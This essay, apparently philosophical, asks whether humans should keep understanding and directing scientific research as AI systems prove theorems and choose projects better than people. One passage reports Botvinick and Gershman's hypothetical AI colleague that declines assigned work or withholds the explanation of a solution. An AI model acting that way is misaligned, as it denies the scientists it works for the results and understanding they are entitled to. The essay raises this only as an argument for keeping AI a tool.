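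People often quote Thurston's essay without its context, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out. He was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. He was partly defending that work, which he insisted he had fully proved, and he wasn't asking mathematicians to accept weaker proofs. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience. Thurston also wrote that formal proofs were, for the time being, "out of reach and mostly irrelevant". They are now within reach, and an AI proof in Lean has all the rigour that Jaffe and Quinn could want. The remaining question is how much is missing when nobody understands the proof.

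Heidari and Mohseni argue that humans may understand less of an AI proof than they did of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians came to accept that proof partly because humans had designed the overall strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases. An AI proof may have no strategy that any human understands. Reading all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take 590 days, and the reader might finish without knowing why the hypothesis is true.

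Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, has an example small enough to follow. AlphaProof, a program from Google DeepMind, solved this problem: find all positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a* stops changing once *n* is large enough. The answer is that *a* and *b* must both be 1. AlphaProof's idea was to look at remainders after division by *ab* + 1, and a short argument then settles the matter:

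1. For infinitely many values of *n*, *ab* + 1 divides both *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a*. It therefore divides their greatest common divisor, and since that stops changing, it does so for every large *n*.
2. For infinitely many other values of *n*, *a*ⁿ and *b*ⁿ both leave a remainder of 1. So *ab* + 1 must also divide 1 + *b* and 1 + *a*.
3. But *ab* + 1 is larger than 1 + *b* unless *a* is 1, and larger than 1 + *a* unless *b* is 1.

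A reader can accept every step and still wonder why anyone would think of *ab* + 1. Venkatesh's own solution shows where it comes from. He used a standard strategy, looking at remainders after division by one prime at a time, and saw that primes dividing *ab* + 1 would cause trouble. Number theorists can use this strategy on many other problems. Venkatesh suggests that it suits human minds because it lets people reuse the arithmetic they learned at school, and that there is no particular reason it should suit a machine.

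The same gap exists in physics. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe how Krenn's group uses AI to design experiments. In 2017 the group's software found a new way to entangle photons. The physicists usually need weeks to understand such solutions. More recently the group's software produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that should, in theory, be more sensitive than human designs. The physicists can calculate how these detectors would perform, but after half a year of analysis they still couldn't grasp why the designs worked.

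Some philosophers would say that a formal proof in Lean has everything a proof needs. The Standard View, as Weatherall and Wolfson call it, is that an ordinary proof justifies a theorem only because someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson reply that a correct proof may establish something of no interest, or teach mathematicians nothing. They also claim that a proof no human can understand doesn't contribute to what mathematicians do. This seems too strong. Many papers contain results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then so is this", and a Lean proof of the hypothesis would turn all of these into theorems, even if no one could understand it. Weatherall and Wolfson themselves allow that a theorem can be valuable just because other proofs use it.

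Heidari and Mohseni want papers to label such findings, just as they would label an unexplained treatment, and to disclose when an argument relies on one. Researchers would then try to explain first the results whose failure would do the most harm and those on which the most other work depends. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be among the first.

### Scientists already depend on experts

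Researchers couldn't get far if they believed only what they could check. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, starting with the fact that smoking causes lung cancer. He also believes in relativity, though he suspects he could never follow the mathematics behind it. Suppose Ann has evidence for a claim, and Bob doesn't but has good reason to think she does. Hardwig argues that it is rational for Bob to believe the claim, even if he couldn't understand the evidence. Bob's beliefs would be less reliable if he tried to work everything out for himself, so "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". This raises the question of why Bob couldn't rely on an AI system in the same way he relies on Ann.

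Heidari and Mohseni answer that when Bob relies on Ann, somebody in the community understands the claim, and others can question her and hold her responsible. When no human understands what an AI system has produced, there is no such person to question or hold responsible. Hardwig's own argument gives them some support, because he says a chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence.

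Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that the usual account of how scientists depend on one another breaks down with opaque AI. On that account, scientists need to trust each other, and they can trust only those who can answer for their actions. Ortmann (2025) replies in *Of opaque oracles* that scientists can place this trust in someone who has tested the system. His example is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its inner workings are largely unintelligible, but he thinks scientists can rely on it if trustworthy researchers have tested it properly and found it reliable.

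Ortmann seems right about when people should believe an AI system. If a program has made 1,000 varied predictions and 980 were correct, a biologist has good reason to believe its next prediction of the same kind, whether or not anyone understands it. Heidari and Mohseni more or less accept this. They say that reliability may be enough for knowledge but that science also aims at understanding. Ortmann's objection defeats the claim that people can't trust AI results they don't understand, but not the claim that people want more from science than results they can trust. The program's record is also much weaker evidence about a new kind of protein, where someone who understood the subject would have more to go on.

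### Could AI belong to the scientific community?

Perhaps humans don't need to be the ones who understand. If AI systems can propose, explain and criticize claims, people could count them as members of the scientific community, which would then understand whatever its AI members understood. Some scientists already think of AI in roughly this way. In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), a debate among four groups of researchers, Eric Schulz and his co-authors argue that working with a language model is not fundamentally different from working with a research assistant or a doctoral student.

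Heidari and Mohseni reply that admitting AI wouldn't help, because science serves human ends, and understanding serves those ends only when humans have it. They also point out that AI systems don't currently answer for their claims as scientists do. Colleagues can't punish an AI system, and it has no reputation to lose. They accept that this may change, and say the wider community would then have to decide how to share the direction of science with AI.

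The reply that science serves human ends does not refute the objection. Most people will never understand quantum field theory, and as individuals they may not care whether the expert who does is a person or a machine, provided that the machine explains it just as well. To show that it matters whether *some* human understands, Heidari and Mohseni have to go back to their three grounds, which are reasonable: that the achievement is worth having for humanity as a whole, that human experts can check the machine, and that a society needs members who understand its choices if it is to make them itself.

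Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman, who also took part in the debate, are less willing to compromise. They argue that holding an AI system accountable would mean acknowledging it as a person, which would have undesirable consequences. Unlike a tool that suggests a better way to fold proteins, an AI colleague might say that it would rather study something else, or that it had solved an important problem but didn't feel like explaining the solution. They conclude that AI should remain a tool, however intelligent it becomes.

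### Science has always lost some understanding

Science has managed even though few physicists can derive all the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni think AI is different in two ways. First, when researchers gave up a task in the past, other people, such as specialists and toolmakers, usually took over the understanding that went with it. Second, earlier tools did single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can do every step, including the criticism through which people would otherwise notice its mistakes.

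Rapid progress in mathematics has not always been good for the field. As a young mathematician, Thurston proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out". Graduate students stopped studying it, and he eventually moved on too. By 1994 he thought that few people understood anything close to what experts had known then, though many interesting questions were still open. He blamed his papers, which were hard to follow without a background that few readers had. He had also assumed that people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and get credit for their own theorems.

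This episode supports both sides of the argument. Mathematicians lost a good deal of understanding without AI, and mathematics as a whole carried on. But the loss took only a few years, and it happened because one person was proving theorems much faster than everyone else, as AI is now doing across much of mathematics.

In his next field, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, Thurston instead wrote notes to try to convey how he thought, and sent them to about 1,200 people, many of whom ran seminars on them. People could study AI proofs through similar notes, but somebody would have to write them.

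### If people knew that AI was reliable and aligned

Suppose people found out, without relying on AI, that AI systems were reliable and aligned, meaning that they pursued human ends. Heidari and Mohseni say the instrumental ground would then be weaker, but the intrinsic and self-determination grounds would be just as strong.

The effect on their test might be larger than this suggests. They base the understanding part on the intrinsic and instrumental grounds, and the direction part on self-determination. If humans were rarely needed to catch AI's mistakes, the main reason left for the understanding part would be that understanding is good in itself. People differ a lot in how much they care about that. It is also unclear how many researchers this reason would justify, since a few thousand enthusiasts might be enough for humanity to understand its best theories. Of the two grounds, only the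 instrumental one gives people with no interest in science a reason to pay for human experts.

Self-determination would still require people to choose the questions, and choosing well takes some understanding. But it probably takes less than extending a proof or finding the flaw in one.

Even if AI systems were reliable, some instrumental reasons for keeping understanding and direction with humans would remain. A system could still break down, or its owner could withdraw it, and people would then need the skills to continue without it.

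### Human understanding, or just understanding?

Botvinick and Gershman also reach Heidari and Mohseni's main conclusions, that humans should choose the problems and that human understanding should remain a goal. In arguing that humans should choose the problems, they first point out that scientists once treated homosexuality as a disorder and studied genetics through the lens of eugenics, and stopped partly because people's values changed. Researchers might align an AI system with today's values, but Botvinick and Gershman think that letting it govern how those values change would be very different.

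In the same collection by Binz and colleagues, Schulz and his co-authors disagree. They would let an AI system choose research topics if it had a record of choosing fruitful ones and kept to ethical and legal guidelines. Somebody has to decide what counts as fruitful, and Botvinick and Gershman could say that this is the judgement they want people to keep. But people could make it afterwards, by looking at what the AI had produced. Funders already do something similar when they give a good scientist money and let her work on what she likes, although in that case a human still chooses the topic.

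Evans and Duede (2025) write in *After science* that people's ability to control nature is already beginning to outpace their understanding of it. In the past, curiosity led people to seek understanding, which often gave them more control as well. Evans and Duede fear that if whole areas of science now provide control without understanding, people will become less curious and look for fewer new questions, which could reduce understanding further. This fear is plausible, but unexplained results can also make people more curious, as the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem did for some mathematicians.

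Krenn and Champion want definitions of understanding, curiosity and other scientific virtues that apply to machines as well as people, so that engineers can build artificial scientists that have them. For understanding, they draw on the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognize without doing exact calculations. This defines understanding as an ability rather than a feeling, so a machine could in principle have it. But a computer can do exact calculations so easily that it is hard to tell whether it could manage without them. Krenn and Champion therefore prefer to test whether the machine can teach a human what it has found, though they admit that this test is too slow to use on a large scale.

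On curiosity, Krenn and Champion describe programs that learn computer games by trying actions whose results they can't yet predict well. Such programs have learned to play many games without using the score. Krenn and Champion ask how close this comes to human curiosity, and whether wonder, which also involves admiration, is something else.

Heidari and Mohseni claim that humans should understand, whatever machines can do. This doesn't depend on the view that only humans can understand or be curious, which will be harder to maintain if good definitions of understanding and curiosity are found. Krenn and Champion seem to agree that humans should understand. They imagine an oracle that predicts the result of every experiment in particle physics, and say that scientists wouldn't be satisfied with it. They also expect humans to go on setting the main directions of research and deciding how to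 allocate resources.

Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" to close the gap in understanding. It would explain discoveries to scientists, answer their questions, draw diagrams, set exercises and keep track of what they had learned. If it worked well, people could understand a great deal of science that they had no part in discovering. But Krenn and Champion wonder what would motivate scientists to understand the universe once they had gone from exploring it to being students.

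## The case that doing research is valuable in itself

For most of the twentieth century, scientists who wanted to choose their own questions could argue that this freedom also produced the most knowledge, so they rarely had to claim that research was worth doing for its own sake. If AI becomes better than people at both choosing and answering questions, that argument will no longer work, and anyone who wants people to keep doing research will have to explain what is good about people doing it.

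### Free inquiry as the productive choice

In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war, sent the president a plan for peacetime. In *Science The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), he asked the government to pay for basic research, which scientists do without a practical goal, and to let them direct it. He attributed scientific progress to "the free play of free intellects, working on subjects of their own choice". He argued that nobody can tell in advance which project will be useful. Some fraction of basic research is certain to lead to important discoveries, but a government that funds only projects with an obvious use will miss many of them. Bush expected progress against cancer and heart disease, for example, to come from discoveries in unrelated subjects.

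In *The Republic of Science*, Michael Polanyi (1962), a chemist who became a philosopher, explained how scientists can work together without a plan. He imagines a group of helpers who have to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each helper takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few of the pieces will fit together. If one person directs everyone, that person's ideas limit what the group can do. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another and each looks for the next piece that fits whenever someone adds one. Scientists do much the same when they read each other's results and choose their next problem accordingly.

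Polanyi also thought it was impossible to steer basic science towards useful ends. In January 1945, someone on a BBC radio programme asked him and Bertrand Russell about the technical uses of relativity. Neither could think of any, though the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

### If AI chooses better

Neither argument depends on the free intellects being human. Suppose a funder backs 100 projects that scientists chose out of curiosity, and 2 of them lead to something important. By Bush's argument, the funder couldn't have picked out those 2 beforehand. But if an AI system chose 100 projects just as freely and 4 led to something important, the same reasoning would favour the AI's choices. Bush also thought the number of trained scientists was the real limit on new knowledge, but AI can raise that limit without anyone training more scientists.

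Polanyi argues that progress will be fastest if the person most competent to decide each step decides it. In 1962 that meant a scientist rather than an official, but it could come to mean an AI system. His objection to central planning wouldn't rule this out, because thousands of AI agents could each choose their own next step in view of what the others had found. They could also take in all the findings at once and work much faster than human scientists.

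Letting people choose their own research would still have some productive value as long as AI's time was scarce. Polanyi asks only that nobody else could do a scientist's work better without abandoning a problem of their own and slowing science overall. His argument still holds if an AI system could do a person's work better but has something more valuable to do. But it doesn't protect anyone's freedom to choose what to work on. In the worked example, the efficient allocation assigned everyone to checks, whatever they were curious about.

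People may also want to keep human researchers until they know how well AI chooses what to study. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, takes this view in *Math after AI* (2026). He points out that in 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy could see no military use for number theory or relativity. Cryptography now relies on number theory, and satellite navigation relies on relativity. Because such uses take so long to appear, Barak argues, nobody could soon verify that a community of AI scientists was as good at curiosity-driven research as people have been. A government that dismissed its mathematicians in 2027 might not discover its mistake until 2060. This is a good reason for caution, but it supports keeping human researchers only as insurance, and it would weaken with every year in which AI chose well.

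So people who think humans should keep choosing and solving problems, even when AI is known to do both better, can't rely on Bush or Polanyi. They have to argue that doing research is valuable apart from its results.

### The search and the result

The German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing defended the search for truth as valuable in itself in 1778, during a theological dispute. He imagined God holding all truth in his right hand and, in his left, only the drive to search for it, on the condition that the searcher would always be wrong. Lessing chose the left hand. In an 1884 translation quoted by WIST, an online collection of quotations, a man's worth lies in "the honest pains he has taken to get at truth". Lessing reasoned that people develop their powers by searching, whereas possessing the truth makes them lazy and proud.

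Lessing's choice is hard to accept literally, since a researcher who knew that all her conclusions would be false would have little reason to prefer one to another. God also makes him choose between the truth and the search for it, whereas an AI system that has found the truth doesn't stop anyone from searching for it. And Lessing is choosing only for himself, but someone who delays a medical discovery for the sake of the search is also choosing for the patients.

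Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington, makes a more modest version of Lessing's point. His *In Defense of (Human-led) Science* says that "doing science is not the same thing as producing science". A doctoral student produces a dissertation, but she also learns to think differently, and Shah counts this change as part of the value of science. The change is real, but it may not require new discoveries. Students already learn a great deal by working out results that their teachers know. Perhaps they learn something more from a problem nobody has solved, such as how to decide when to give up.

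Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) separates doing from results more cleanly. His well-known experience machine would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought people would refuse to plug in, partly because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they had done them. He then added a result machine, which produces in the world whatever result you would have produced. If you would have developed a vaccine, the vaccine exists and real people are saved. Nozick still found such machines disturbing, because they would live people's lives for them. Perhaps, he wrote, what people want is "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality".

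The result machine keeps a scientist's output the same but removes the work of producing it, so it is a good test of whether doing research has any value in itself. A scientist who would hesitate to hand her career over to it must care about something besides her findings. But AI, unlike Nozick's machine, offers results that the person would never have reached. A mathematician could consistently refuse a machine that proved her own ten theorems and accept one that proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Physics World, one mathematician told an audience at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that he really wanted to see a proof of the hypothesis, and that if human mathematicians had to "become priests to oracles", so be it. The result machine therefore gives people a reason to think that doing research has some value in itself, but it doesn't show how much output would be worth giving up for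 it.

### Being first

Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, grew up believing that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well. His *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025) compares today's researchers with the last polar explorers. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911. Robert Falcon Scott arrived a month later, saw Amundsen's flag and was devastated. "A territory, once seen, can't be seen first again", Lederman writes, and if AI explores all the remaining territory, people can no longer live lives of discovery. If discovery is valuable in its own right, this could be an irreparable loss.

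Lederman no longer believes that doing research is valuable in itself. He argues that if people learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, they wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he still relieved a great deal of suffering. He concludes that what matters about a discovery is what it brings about, such as understanding, the discoverer's joy or the solution to a practical problem.

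The example doesn't quite support this conclusion. The alien's penicillin never reached Earth, so Fleming's discovery made as much difference as people had thought. If the alien had sent crates of the drug to every hospital in 1900, Fleming could still have noticed his mould in 1928 and enjoyed working out what it did, but he would have saved nobody. An AI system whose results everyone can read is like the alien who sends the crates. Lederman seems right that it doesn't matter much who is first in the history of the universe, but being first among those who can share results matters more, because only the first of them adds to what the others can know or do.

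*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) describes a case from the summer of 2026. The mathematician Ronnie Cheng had finished a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, and before releasing it he gave the problem to an AI system called Danus. Without access to the paper, Danus solved the problem and wrote an equivalent proof. If Danus had done so a year earlier, Cheng could still have found the proof independently and understood it just as well, but other mathematicians would have learned nothing new from his proof.

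Some of the things that researchers value therefore survive when AI finds a result before them, and others don't:

| What a researcher may want | Is it still available once AI has the result? |
|---|---|
| To work the result out | Yes, if the researcher doesn't look at the answer |
| To understand it | Yes, by working it out or from a good explanation |
| To become a better thinker | Probably, though open problems may teach more than solved ones |
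| To be the first to know it | No |
| To give others something they lacked | Not by finding the result, but perhaps by explaining it better |

Any number of people can derive the same theorem and understand it fully, but only one party can be the first to find it. A faster AI system takes that chance away from people, even if it explains everything perfectly and nobody forbids them to do research. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, suggests that mathematicians used to think of themselves as mountain climbers and may soon be miners, working with AI machines or competing against them. The mining comparison fits first discoveries because ore can be dug up only once, whereas thousands of people can climb a mountain after the first ascent.

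Opportunities to be first can be scarce even though there are infinitely many theorems to prove. A mathematician could always choose one so obscure that nobody had asked an AI system about it, but people mostly want to be first to discover something that others care about, and others will give those questions to AI. If a good problem takes a person a year and an AI system a day, the person will be first only if nobody who cares about the answer has an AI system work on it for a day during that year.

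People can also share in being first by directing an AI system, as Alpöge did with the Riemann hypothesis. How much of the achievement is theirs depends on what they contributed. Weinreich compares the worst case to a trick any novice can use to beat a chess grandmaster. The novice plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. This guarantees either a win and a loss or two draws, but nobody would be impressed by the win.

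Explaining AI's results may not remain a job for humans either. After an AI system disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, for dimensions three and above, Terence Tao wrote a blog post to help people understand the counterexample. Weinreich points out that the post reported explanations Tao had got from AI, as Tao disclosed.

### Togelius's protest

In December 2025, a panel at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, discussed plans to replace humans at every stage of research. Julian Togelius, who works on AI methods that people use to automate science, stood up in the audience and told the panelists that what they were doing was evil. In *Please, don't automate science!*, Togelius (2025) explains that the room was full of researchers, most of them young, who had come because they loved research. He wanted to know why anyone would take away their opportunity to contribute to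 science.

Togelius objects to strong automation of science, which makes people redundant, but not to what he calls weak science automation, in which they keep important roles. One of the panelists asked whether he would really rather have the joy of doing science than a cure for cancer. He answered that people will cure cancer eventually, and that finding a cure faster isn't worth it if humans can never do science again.

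This answer is brave but hard to accept. The delay would harm people who have cancer now, most of whom will never do any research. Togelius's position is less callous than it first sounds, because he is weighing their lives against a permanent loss to every later generation. However, only a small fraction of people have ever found their meaning in research, and the others wouldn't lose theirs if people stopped doing it. A society also doesn't have to make the same choice for all of science. It could automate the search for cancer drugs as far as possible and still keep people at work in number theory, where a delay wouldn't kill anyone.

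Lederman thinks there is something narcissistic about regretting the end of other people's suffering because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero. Togelius makes a similar accusation against researchers who automate science, saying that they get the intellectual satisfaction of inventing the methods and leave their students and children nothing to contribute. Lederman's accusation seems fair when the research would relieve suffering, and Togelius's seems fair when people do the research mainly because they want to know the answer.

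Lederman and Togelius also disagree about whether later generations would be worse off. Lederman compares his grief to what people feel about the dying dialects of Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his wife grew up, which have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts. The loss is real, but even the old people don't want to go back fifty years, when it was harder to be sure of a meal. He expects a world without necessary work to be better overall, and thinks his children's generation will know how to live in it. Togelius thinks the next generation would lose the most meaningful activity there is, and he would presumably say so even if they never missed it.

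In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) partly supports Togelius. Philosophers often reply to worries about automation that people can find meaning in family, hobbies or civic life. Scripter answers that people can't simply exchange one source of meaning for another, because what is meaningful to them depends on the lives they have already led. A biologist who has studied the same family of beetles for thirty years can't make up for losing that work by taking up the piano, however rewarding it is. This argument is convincing about people who are already researchers, but it implies much less about a child who hasn't yet become attached to anything, and Scripter is concerned mainly with the period of transition. The argument is therefore a better reason to automate research slowly than to reserve it for people permanently.

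To defend a permanent place for human researchers, Togelius needs the stronger claim that contributing to knowledge is better than the other things people could do with their lives. He makes this claim but doesn't argue for it, and someone who has devoted her life to nursing or music may well disagree.

### Mathematics without AI

Weinreich wants mathematicians to oppose AI in their field altogether, partly because he considers AI companies dangerous partners and partly because of what he believes mathematics is for. He thinks mathematicians care more about solving problems than about having the solutions. Their colleagues invite them to speak about whatever they last proved, however unimportant. They value hard problems partly because these lead to more research, and they often avoid competing over a problem because it is important. Weinreich concludes, as he thinks Thurston did, that the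 practice of mathematics is an end in itself. On this view, a paper is mainly a certificate that its author has practised mathematics and understood a piece of it.

These habits suggest that mathematicians value the practice, but not that they value results much less. Mathematicians give their most prestigious prizes to people who solve famous problems, not to those who work just as hard and fail.

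Weinreich proposes that departments reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI, and give AI-free papers more weight in tenure decisions. He also suggests that journals replace authorship with what he calls co-ownership. Anyone who could demonstrate the command of a work now expected of its author would become a co-owner, even years after publication. This is his most interesting idea, because hundreds of people could earn professional credit for a theorem that only one person can be the first to discover. Weinreich admits that checking their understanding would take an immense amount of time, but he thinks mathematicians would have the time if they no longer wrote papers, and that it sounds like fun.

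About 150 mathematicians wrote to him in the six weeks after he first circulated the essay. Their response led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which had about 700 members by late September 2026. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) also discusses how the profession should respond to AI and puts total opposition at one end of the range of options.

Barak thinks Weinreich's proposal suits a view of mathematics as an art but can't work for the whole academic field. Archimedes, Newton and Gauss all cared deeply about applications, and nobody who cares about applications can ignore discoveries made with AI. Barak also asks whether an AI-free paper could cite results that others had obtained with AI. If it couldn't, and AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the paper's author would have to treat the hypothesis as an open question even though she knew it was true. If it could,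 AI-free mathematics would soon depend on a large body of work done by AI.

The objection about applications is decisive against banning AI from mathematics but much weaker against the reserved posts. Weinreich says that departments could at least ensure that human mathematicians "persist as a minority", and a minority can leave the applications to others. The difficulty about citations remains, but the minority could accept it by allowing themselves to use any known result and insisting only on doing their own part of the work unaided.

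Barak agrees with Weinreich that usefulness isn't all that matters. Curiosity-based science, he writes, "is good in itself", and number theory would have been beautiful without cryptography. But number theory would be just as beautiful if AI had discovered all of it. A subject's beauty is a reason for people to study it, but not clearly a reason for them to extend it themselves. Barak gives a better reason when he describes what he used to enjoy most, staring at a blank sheet of paper and feeling that he was exploring the unknown with only his mind. He doesn't expect people to keep working in quite that way, but he hopes they will still make discoveries with AI's help, and says he wants no part in an AI revolution that has no room for human scientists.

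### People still play chess

Computers have been better than people at chess since the late 1990s, but people still play it. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, though many of those accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and a popular television series brought in many new players. Perhaps research could survive AI in the same way.

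Professional Go players got better at the game after machines surpassed them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances compared with the alternatives. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were better than earlier novelties. Some of the improvement may come from players memorizing what the programs do, but professionals plainly didn't give up on thinking about Go because a machine was better at it.

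One of the NeurIPS panelists put the comparison to Togelius and suggested that people could do science as a hobby while computers did the real science. As Togelius describes the idea, these hobbyists would work far behind the leading edge of research, perhaps on gaps that AI systems had left because they weren't worth filling. He found this a very unsatisfying answer. He loves games, but he doesn't think playing them is as meaningful as advancing human knowledge.

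Lederman borrows a definition from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who described games as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A chess player could knock over the opponent's king by hand, but agrees not to. The obstacle a researcher faces is normally necessary, because nobody has the answer. Once an AI system has it, a person who sets out to find it unaided has chosen an unnecessary obstacle, and the research has become a game. It may be an excellent game, and Lederman thinks such projects could give people a good deal of purpose, but it is no longer what Togelius wanted to do.

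Long before computers could play chess well, Polanyi noticed another difference between chess and science. The members of a chess team would win just as many games if they never heard about each other's results, whereas scientists cut off from each other would soon run out of good problems. A computer's victory at chess therefore doesn't affect the game two people play the next day, but once an AI system makes a discovery, nobody else can be the first to make it.

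Fans and sponsors can support a few hundred chess professionals because many people enjoy watching them play. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (2026) observes that art has an audience far beyond artists, but that advanced mathematics is appreciated mostly by fellow experts. A field such as matroid theory is therefore unlikely to attract a paying audience.

The best players may suffer even when a game flourishes. Lee Sedol retired three years after his defeat, saying that even if he became the best player there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Jason Polak, commenting on Lederman's essay, argues that computers have made world championship chess less interesting by turning so much of it into technical preparation. He adds that people want to see a human being jump, but want the product from intellectual work. Lederman replied that people could come to value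 the human activity in intellectual work too.

The chess comparison is a good answer to anyone who fears that people will lose all interest in thinking once machines do it better. But it doesn't address Togelius's complaint, because he is concerned with contributing to knowledge, which chess players were never trying to do. We would have to measure how many researchers share his complaint, and how strongly.

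### Who should pay?

If doing research is good for the people who do it, they have a reason to do it, but taxpayers don't automatically have a reason to fund it. In Boston Review, the mathematician Michael Harris recalls a Belgian colleague explaining that mathematicians choose their profession "because we like it". Another Belgian, Pierre Deligne, decided on a career in mathematics when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". Many other people would like to be paid for doing what they enjoy, but most have to pay for their hobbies themselves.

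Polanyi and Bush both defended scientists' freedom, but neither asked the public to pay for scientists' enjoyment. Polanyi explicitly denied that society was subsidizing "the private intellectual pleasure of scientists". He thought voters cared about the nature of things for its own sake, and pointed to newspapers' excitement about new findings in astronomy. But AI could supply such findings too. Readers might care less about a discovery that no person had made, though we can't tell from his examples whether they would. Bush wanted scholarships to draw into science only as many talented young people as it needed, given the nation's other needs. That rule would justify hardly any scholarships if science came to need very few people.

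Weinreich asks how mathematicians can persuade politicians to fund them "if mathematicians aren't required for research". He means this as a warning about what AI will do to the profession, but it is equally a problem for AI-free mathematics, which would need public money to pay people for work that machines could do faster.

The value of doing research can still justify some public spending, just as the value of playing sport justifies public swimming pools, but it favours spreading the money across many people. Suppose a government pays 100 mathematicians $100,000 a year each, AI could produce all their results at negligible cost, and the only remaining benefit is what the mathematicians themselves get out of the work. The same $10 million could give 10,000 people a $1,000 course in which they worked on mathematics with a good teacher. Each of them would get less out of it than a professional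 who spends years absorbed in a problem, but the salaries would be the better use of the money only if each got less than a hundredth as much.

Professional researchers would have a stronger claim if they also did something for other people. Barak expects education to remain one of the main jobs of mathematicians, and thinks an educated society will matter even more if humans are to keep control of their future. The public could reasonably pay for some research time if it made people better teachers, or if it maintained the expertise that Heidari and Mohseni want as a check on AI. In both cases, though, taxpayers would be paying for a benefit to themselves, and researchers' enjoyment would be a welcome extra.

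Barak also points out that salaries for pure research are fairly recent. Before the royal academies and research universities, many scientists depended on noble patrons. Darwin had private wealth, Newton worked at the Royal Mint, and Fermat had a job in law. Researchers whom AI had made unnecessary could work in their spare time, as Fermat did, and they might have far more of it than he had if AI makes society rich. But Fermat could add to human knowledge, which an amateur working after AI may not be able to do.

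## Whether a better measure of value removes the conflict

A defender of efficiency can agree that people care about more than output and still deny that the most efficient division of research ever conflicts with the most desirable one. On this view, the two seem to conflict only because the measure of efficiency omits things people value, such as autonomy, curiosity or understanding. If people add these to the objective function, the division that maximizes it will be the one they have most reason to choose, because the function already includes all their reasons.

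### Putting a price on an hour of ideas

In the worked example, moving one human hour from checks to ideas means 1.5 fewer findings. Suppose people also value humans having the ideas, apart from the findings, and can express that value in findings. Then the only thing left to disagree about is how many findings an hour of it is worth. If the answer is more than 1.5, humans should have the ideas, and if it is less, they should do the checks.

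With a fixed price per hour, the answer is always all checks or all ideas. But people would probably care more about the first few hours than about the last few. Suppose the first hour is worth 3 findings, and the value of each further hour falls steadily until the hundredth is worth nothing. Humans should then keep taking on ideas until one more hour is worth only 1.5 findings, which happens halfway:

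| Human hours on ideas | Findings | Total value if every hour is worth 1 finding | Total value if every hour is worth 2 | Total value if the worth falls from 3 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 50 | 425 | 475 | 525 | 537.5 |
| 100 | 350 | 450 | 550 | 500 |

The claim that a better measure of value removes the conflict is hard to reject, because anyone who can consistently rank a handful of options from best to worst can also give them numbers so that better options get higher ones. Those numbers are an objective function, and the person's favourite option maximizes it. If a researcher always knows which division she would choose, her choices limit what number autonomy could have, even if she insists that nobody can put a number on it.

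Calculating how many findings an institute gives up so that its researchers can have ideas also exposes inconsistencies it might not have noticed. The institute may give up 2 findings an hour for its physicists but refuse to give up 1 an hour for its chemists. It then needs a reason for treating them differently.

### When it matters who chooses

Amartya Sen points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) that preferences can depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. His example is a guest at a garden party who would happily sit in the most comfortable chair if the host put her there, but who wouldn't rush to take it herself. A list of who sits where leaves out how she came to have the chair, which matters to her.

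The table of findings also leaves out whether researchers chose how to divide their time. The staff of an institute could choose to split their time equally between ideas and checks, or scheduling software could assign them the same split. Either way there are 425 findings and 50 hours spent on ideas, but researchers who value their individual autonomy would much prefer to make the choice themselves.

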